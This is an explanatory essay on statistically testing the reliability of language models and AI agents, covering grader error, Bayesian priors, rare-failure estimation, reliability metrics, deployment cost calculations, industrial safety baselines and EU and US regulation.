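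Changing the model or the prompt can make all the earlier runs irrelevant. Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could avoid retesting from scratch by extrapolating from past repairs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach their target, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. A conventional repair also usually leaves most of a program unchanged, whereas a new sentence in a prompt can affect every answer a model gives.

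A company can retest the model on the same 3,000 ledgers after each change. But if its engineers adjust the prompt until those ledgers pass, passing them no longer shows how the model will do on others.

### When the grader makes more mistakes than the model

Testers rarely check thousands of results by hand. They rely on a program, a second model or a list of reference answers, any of which can be wrong. If the grader rejects a share $a$ of correct results and misses a share $m$ of failures, a model with a true failure rate of $p$ will appear to fail at a rate of

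$$f = p(1-m) + (1-p)a$$

Suppose the model fails 0.1% of the time, and the grader marks 1% of correct results as failures and misses 20% of real failures. The apparent failure rate is 1.08%, and about 93% of the reported failures are false alarms. A perfect model would appear to fail 1% of the time, so no number of tests could show a rate of 0.1% without a further check.

False alarms are fairly easy to correct because this grader would report about 32 failures in 3,000 runs, and a person could review them all. Missed failures are harder to correct because they are hidden among thousands of passes. If the grader reports no failures, the rule of three limits only $p(1-m)$, the rate of failures it catches. If $m$ is 20%, showing that the true failure rate is at most one in a thousand takes 2,995 divided by 0.8, or about 3,740 runs. The tester can estimate $m$ by planting errors. A grader that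 catches all 14 planted errors probably misses no more than 20% of errors, if the planted ones are as easy to notice as real ones.

Real graders can be much less accurate than this target requires. In ShellBench, people disagreed with 6% of the automated passes they checked. Those tasks were harder to judge than a column of figures, but if such a grader reported no failures, the true failure rate could still be several percent.

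Wrong reference answers cause a similar problem. If two out of 1,000 are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 99.8%. A score of 100% should make the tester suspicious, because the model must have given the same two wrong answers, perhaps after seeing them in training. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues accept that scoring can be noisy, but their method assumes the scores are correct.

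### Using earlier evidence

Bayesian inference combines test results with what the tester believed beforehand, called the prior. If the tester starts with no view and treats every success rate as equally likely, then after $N$ clean runs the chance that the next $m$ will also be clean is

$$\frac{N+1}{N+m+1}$$

After 2,995 clean runs, the chance that the next 1,000 runs are also clean is 75%, and the chance that the next 2,996 are all clean is only 50%. With this prior, a tester needs 2,994 clean runs to be 95% sure that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand, only one fewer than the rule of three requires.

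A favourable prior can save much more, but the tester has to justify it. Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for a limited belief, such as being 90% sure that the model fails at most once in 10,000 runs. It then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this belief. Let $c$ be the initial confidence that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$, and let $b$ be the rate that the tester wants to rule out. In the worst case, the rate is exactly $\epsilon$ with probability $c$ and just above $b$ otherwise. After $n$ clean runs, the confidence that the rate is at most $b$ is therefore at least

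$$\frac{c(1-\epsilon)^n}{c(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-c)(1-b)^n}$$

With $c = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $b = 0.001$, this reaches 95% after 830 clean runs. A tester who is only 50% sure at the start needs 3,270, which is more than the rule of three requires. The method works for trigger-free errors because it uses only the number of failures. The 90% is hard to justify, because the obvious evidence for it is clean runs of an earlier version, and the new version may fail in different ways.

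The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, HIP-LLM, lets testers use related evidence and admit doubt about their priors. It groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python. A subdomain with few tests borrows evidence from others in its domain. The tester gives a range of priors, and the result is also a range. In the paper's illustration, a coin lands heads three times in ten, and the priors are worth between one and three earlier heads and between one and three earlier tails. The estimated chance of heads is then between 29% and 43%. (The paper gives 31% to 38%.)

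Borrowing evidence assumes that related tasks have related failure rates. This is plausible for general coding skill but less so for a rare error, as thousands of domestic invoices handled without error are little evidence about German ones. The experiments also used models that succeeded on 42% to 91% of tasks, so failures were far from rare. In every small-sample simulation, the simplest Bayesian method's error fell within HIP-LLM's range of errors. The large-sample results are hard to interpret because in two of the three comparisons HIP-LLM's median estimates lie outside its 90% intervals, which is impossible.

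HIP-LLM also assumes that every task starts in a new session and that results are independent. It excludes agents whose later tasks depend on memory of earlier ones, and recommends other models for them.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how close a model came to failing. If a tester can read the model's token probabilities, calculating the chance of failure once may replace thousands of runs. If the model reasons before answering, the tester must still average over many runs, because a single run that happens to avoid a bad line of reasoning will make the risk look too low.

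Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a different source of randomness. They tried to estimate the probability that a model with greedy decoding outputs a particular token when its input is random. Ordinary sampling is nearly useless when this probability is far below $1/n$, because a tester who tries $n$ inputs will almost always see no cases of the token, whether the true probability is one in ten billion or billions of times smaller.

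One of their approaches searches for inputs that make the model produce the token, then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Another records the model's internal activity on $n$ ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines parts from different inputs to make $n^2$ artificial cases. This second approach assumes that the two parts vary independently.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. The searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. Recombination gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. Recombination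 doesn't require a known trigger, but the tester needs access to the model's internal activity and must specify which output counts as a failure. Producing a single token with a four-layer model is also very different from completing a ledger with a full-size one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used ordinary test inputs to forecast failures in a much larger set of inputs. They estimated the probability that each test input would produce a certain unwanted answer, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. If one test input in 100 has a failure probability of at least $10^{-4}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-3}$, their formula multiplies the exponent by 3/4 for each tenfold increase in the number of inputs. The next two exponents are −2.25 and −1.69, so the worst of 10,000 inputs should have a failure probability of about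 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 requests for dangerous information from a sample of 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many inputs, and always drew the test and deployment inputs from the same source.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail if the trend among the highest probabilities does not continue, or if the test set lacks the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion real ones will include about a hundred. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest risk of an offensive reply for all eleven models tested. Schwarzer and Niekum propose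 training the model itself until the forecasts become accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

For errors with no known trigger, extrapolation works only if the trigger also raises the risk slightly on some ordinary inputs. The tester might then use slightly confusing columns of figures to predict the risk on a very confusing one. If every column carries the same small risk, there is no trend to extend, and the tester can average the measured probabilities. Extrapolation will miss a trigger that has no effect until it appears, such as a German number format.

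Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead estimate how often a model fails on one fixed input. They alter the model so that it fails more often, then give each failure less weight to correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular bad answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly running the original model, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But harmless rewording of the input could change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

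This method needs an altered model that makes the same errors as the original, only more often. Angell and colleagues built theirs from examples of safe and unsafe answers, but there is no comparable way to build one for errors with no known cause. Raising the temperature would also produce more errors, but over thousands of tokens of thinking, the corrections for the higher temperature would vary so much that a few runs could dominate the estimate.

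A tester who mainly wants to find failures can do extra runs on the inputs that seem most likely to fail. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to choose these inputs from prompts that have each been run only a few times. This method can find sporadic errors before anyone knows what triggers them, as long as the early results give some sign of where to look. The rule of three no longer applies to the combined results, because the tester deliberately chose inputs that differ from ordinary work.

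## Deciding whether a model is reliable enough to deploy

Tests can show that a model fails on at most one job in a thousand, but a company also needs to know how much harm those failures could do before it decides whether to use the model. Two accounting agents may both fail at that rate. One files a taxi fare under the wrong heading, and a bookkeeper corrects it at the end of the month. The other pays a supplier twice, and nobody notices for a year. By then the supplier has gone bankrupt, and the company may be unable to recover the money.

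An average failure rate doesn't show how much harm a failure does, whether anyone notices it or whether it can be undone. It also doesn't show whether anyone can predict which jobs are likely to go wrong. If a model mostly fails on handwritten invoices, the company can give those to a person. It can't do that with sporadic errors, like the slip at the fifty-eighth figure, because it can't tell in advance which jobs will have them.

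### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and other industries judge reliability, and used what they found to define twelve metrics for AI agents. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
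| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail; when data formats change; when the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule; mildness of the violations when it does |

Outcome consistency is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of an agent's runs of a task that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do, so an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, an earlier formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so older consistency figures aren't comparable. The corrected score still tends to overstate consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on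 every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it scores 0.2 on average.

The robustness metrics divide an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when the requests are reworded, the score is 0.9.

The predictability measures use the confidence rating the agent gives after each task. Calibration compares those ratings with how often the agent succeeds. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings score 0.5 on average. An agent that rates every task at 70% and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its ratings to choose which tasks to review. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of $1-(c-y)^2$ over all tasks, where $c$ is the agent's confidence and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

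Rabanser and colleagues measure safety by having a language model check the record of each task for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check. The model rates each violation as low, medium or high severity, which count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is one minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters, but the safety score has the same weakness.

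The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. None of the twelve metrics measures whether anyone would notice a failure or could undo it, since that depends on the systems and people around the agent.

### What 15 models scored

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and using files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model ran every task five times, at temperature zero where its provider allowed this.

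Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

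Most models handled tool failures well, but the test was mild. The software picked 20% of tool calls to fail, then automatically retried each one up to three times, so going by the published pseudocode, only about 2% of calls would have returned an error to the agent. Rewording the request was a harder test, and some models lost much more accuracy than others.

On the dashboard, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, with a correlation of about 0.92 between the two. Much of this correlation comes from the Brier score, which partly rewards accuracy. An agent that reports 90% confidence every time scores 0.83 if it is right on 80% of tasks and 0.35 if it is right on 20%, though in both cases its confidence ratings can't help users tell its successes from its failures.

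Outcome consistency does not rise steadily with accuracy. It is 0.87 for an agent with 79.0% accuracy, 0.55 for one with 50.3%, and 0.80 for the weakest agent, which nearly always fails. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is therefore plausible, but the size of the lag depends on how one calculates the reliability score. A score that starts near 0.7 also has less room to rise than an accuracy that starts below 20%.

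Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *New Paper* that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they made it before running the experiments. A reviewer on PREreview, a website for reviews of preprints, objected that the paper uses equal weights without explaining how to adapt them to a particular use, and that correlated metrics might count the same property twice. The weights matter because the agent that handles rewording best also has the lowest outcome consistency of the 15 agents, so two companies with different priorities could reasonably place it at opposite ends of their rankings.

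Two benchmarks are also a small sample. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how dependable a ranking of models is, with higher scores meaning more dependable. It projects a score of 0.44 when all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number of tasks is spread over nine. The model that judges safety is another source of error. In a different kind of judging task, reported in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 made the same comparisons three times, and all three verdicts agreed in 76.3% of cases.

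Some users don't want consistency. Someone looking for advertising campaign ideas, for example, wouldn't want an agent that gave the same five every time. Even when a task has one right answer, an agent that can try several methods may get past an obstacle that would stop an agent with only one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving out metrics that don't suit the task. A company that uses an agent to process invoices might ignore the order in which it opens files but require the same final entry each time it processes the same invoice.

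### Whether capability brings reliability

A more basic objection is that reliability needs no separate measurement because better models will be reliable anyway. This is partly right, because a model with very high average accuracy must also have consistent outcomes. At an average accuracy of $a$, outcome consistency is at least $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfect model would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

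Several results support the objection. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, the stronger model's advantage was mostly in reliability. On Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions, the best model's remaining errors were nearly all systematic. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran five agents on 39 tasks that involve reproducing published research, a test on which the best agents now score close to 100%. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent.

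The agents passed 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and their confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong answers no better than guessing. Confidence varied with the number of error messages an agent had encountered, which was unrelated to whether it succeeded.

*The Capability Frontier* (2026) found no significant correlation between models' reliability and the quality of their answers. However, its reliability measure, like outcome consistency, gives a perfect score for always failing, so a weak model can score as well as a strong one. The finding is therefore poor evidence against the view that capability improves reliability.

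Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think unpredictable errors would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that. A straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. Newer models have since overtaken the newest ones in their study, and on narrow steps such as additions, models from 2025 already came close to 99.99% accuracy. A company with one narrow task needs to measure a model's error rate on that task, because it can't be read from general trends.

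### Ten thousand jobs a day

Suppose a company gives a model 10,000 jobs a day, each with 20 steps, and the model gets one step in 10,000 wrong. It makes about 20 errors in 200,000 steps each day, nearly all in different jobs. If any error spoils a job, about 20 jobs a day are faulty and 99.8% are right. A checker that catches 95% of the faulty jobs misses about one a day, or 365 a year.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the model saves $1 a job, or $10,000 a day, and correcting the errors the checker catches costs very little. The company then breaks even if each undetected failure costs $10,000 on average. A misfiled taxi fare costs far less, but a payment to the wrong account could cost far more.

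This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the checker is a similar model, it may also read the German "1.250" as one and a quarter. Let $b$ be the share of faulty jobs in which the checker always makes the same mistake as the model, and suppose it catches 95% of the rest. The number of undetected faulty jobs a day is

$$20\,\bigl(b+0.05(1-b)\bigr)$$

| Faulty jobs with a shared mistake | Undetected a day | Real catch rate | Break-even cost of a failure |
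|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 95% | $10,000 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 76% | about $2,100 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 47.5% | about $950 |
| All | 20 | 0% | $500 |

The company might not find out which row of the table applies to it. If it tests the checker by planting typing mistakes, which the checker is good at spotting, it will measure a catch rate of 95% whichever row applies. The planted errors have to include some that the model made.

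The average cost of an undetected failure can also be misleading. Suppose 999 in 1,000 are harmless and the other costs $10 million. The average is $10,000, but at one undetected failure a day, the expensive one would come about every 2.7 years. That loss would put a small firm out of business, though a large bank could absorb it. Timing matters too, since a server fault could cause a month's worth of errors in a single afternoon.

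The damage an error does depends largely on what happens after the model produces its output. If a company holds every payment for a day while a program checks it against the purchase order, many expensive failures will cost much less, even though the model is no more accurate.

Useful confidence ratings would help in a similar way. If staff have time to review 100 of the 10,000 jobs each day and choose them at random, they will find one faulty job every five days on average. If half of the faulty jobs were among the 100 with the lowest confidence, staff would find ten a day by reviewing those instead. On τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance for this purpose, so the company would have to test its model's ratings before relying on them.

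### Industrial, aviation and human baselines

Other industries set stricter limits for worse failures. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, and more dangerous hazards require higher levels. The limit takes a different form for systems that act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, than for those that act more often or continuously.

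| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

(Rabanser and colleagues put level 4 at less than 1 in 100,000, which is the lower edge of the band for rare use.)

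The company's one undetected failure in 10,000 jobs seems to fall on the border between levels 3 and 4. But its model does 10,000 jobs a day, so if the jobs were safety functions, the last column would apply. One failure a day is about 0.04 an hour, which is roughly 4,000 times the highest rate allowed at level 1. A failure rate per job can look low simply because the failures are spread over many jobs.

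Aviation authorities aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours and allow milder failures to happen more often. Butler and Finelli showed that no practical amount of testing could confirm such a low rate, so engineers also rely on backup systems, deterministic software and a tightly controlled development process. They can work out what a flight program will do from its code. Nobody can yet predict a language model's behavior from its parameters in this way, so adopting aviation's target without its other evidence would mean little.

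Rabanser and colleagues add that a general-purpose agent has no clear definition of failure, no known mix of inputs and no fixed operating conditions on which to base such a figure. A company that uses a model only to enter invoices can come much closer to providing all three.

Human error is the more natural comparison for office work. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which safety engineers have used since the 1980s, uses an error rate of about 2% for quick, routine tasks that need little skill. For very familiar tasks that trained and motivated people do carefully, with time to correct themselves, the rate is about 0.04%. These are planning values, and the rate in a particular office could be very different. A model that gets one step in 10,000 wrong would make a quarter as many errors as the careful workers.

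A model with a lower error rate than human clerks isn't safer if its errors are worse. A model can repeat a misreading across every invoice from a supplier, whereas ten clerks are unlikely to misread the same invoice in the same way, and one of them may question a payment that is a thousand times too small. The company can measure its clerks' error rate by having two people process the same few thousand jobs separately and checking every disagreement against the original documents. It should then compare the clerks' errors with the model's by cost as well as number.

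### What the rules require

The main legal requirement in Europe comes from the EU AI Act and sets no numerical limit. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently in both throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this purpose.

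The European Commission's *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's purpose and the state of the art, so a provider must still decide whether one failure in a thousand is good enough. Its wording about consistency seems to refer to performance over time, so a system that stayed at 99% accuracy might satisfy it even if its failures were entirely unpredictable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies shortcomings in these provisions.

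Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the AI Act lists as high-risk by use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market before these dates will be covered only if their designs change significantly. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, providers of high-risk systems must still monitor them after release, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on how. Ordinary bookkeeping would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

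In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on standards for agents but has not set reliability thresholds. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the programme, which began in February and covers industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. NIST gives lack of confidence in agents' reliability as one reason for the work.

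In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser and four colleagues urged NIST to standardise tests with repeated runs and altered inputs, and to match requirements to the consequences of failure, as IEC 61508 does. For now, a company that wants a numerical threshold mostly has to choose its own.

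### Building up evidence in stages

Before testing the model, the company should write down what counts as a failure, which failures it can't accept no matter how rare they are, and what results would make it decide against deploying. If it sets these limits after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose ones the model has already met.

The company can then use its own past jobs to test the model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that benchmark results are relevant only as far as the benchmark resembles the real work. Most runs should use different jobs, but a few jobs should be repeated many times to separate sporadic failures from systematic ones. The company should add rare cases, such as foreign invoices, and report their results separately so that they don't distort the average.

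Scoring each step shows where the errors come from and can expose failures that the final result hides. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but never verifies the caller's identity. The caller happens to be the right person, so the agent would pass a test of the outcome alone. If most of the wrong steps are additions, the company can have a program do the addition before going any further.

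Next, the model can process live jobs without authority to act, while staff do the real work. Reviewers then compare the two sets of results. If staff make errors in 0.04% of steps, they will make about 80 errors a day, compared with the model's 20, so reviewers can't assume that staff are right when the two disagree. Reviewers also need to check some jobs on which the two agree, in case both misread the same invoice. A trial like this can't show how suppliers or customers would respond to the model's actions.

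The company could test that with a limited release in which the model handles 100 randomly chosen jobs a day, with each payment capped and delayed by a day. If staff picked the jobs, they might choose easy ones. At the error rate in the example, about six of the 3,000 jobs in a month would be faulty.

Staff could approve each of the agent's results before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that moderate reliability may be enough with this kind of review. But a reviewer who sees 499 correct jobs for every faulty one may stop looking closely. Planting a few known errors each week would show how many the reviewers catch.

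At full volume, the company can monitor the daily count of faulty jobs. If errors are independent and average 20 a day, a day with 35 or more would happen by chance only about once in two years, so it would justify stopping the model and looking for a cause. The count excludes errors that the checker misses. If one job in 10,000 has an undetected error, an audit of 100 random jobs a day would find one about every 100 days. Bank reconciliations and suppliers' complaints may reveal such errors sooner, and the company should trace each error to the step that went wrong.

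A new model, prompt, tool or checker can change the error rate, and the Princeton response warns that newer models are not always more reliable. After each change, the company should rerun its recorded jobs, along with new ones that nobody has used to adjust the prompt. If the change is large, it should also repeat the trial in which the system has no authority to act. It also needs a way to go back to the old version. If the error rate doubled at full volume, faulty jobs would rise from 20 a day to 40, and the company would notice within a day. At 100 jobs a day, the doubling would add only about six faulty jobs a month, which the company could easily mistake for bad luck.
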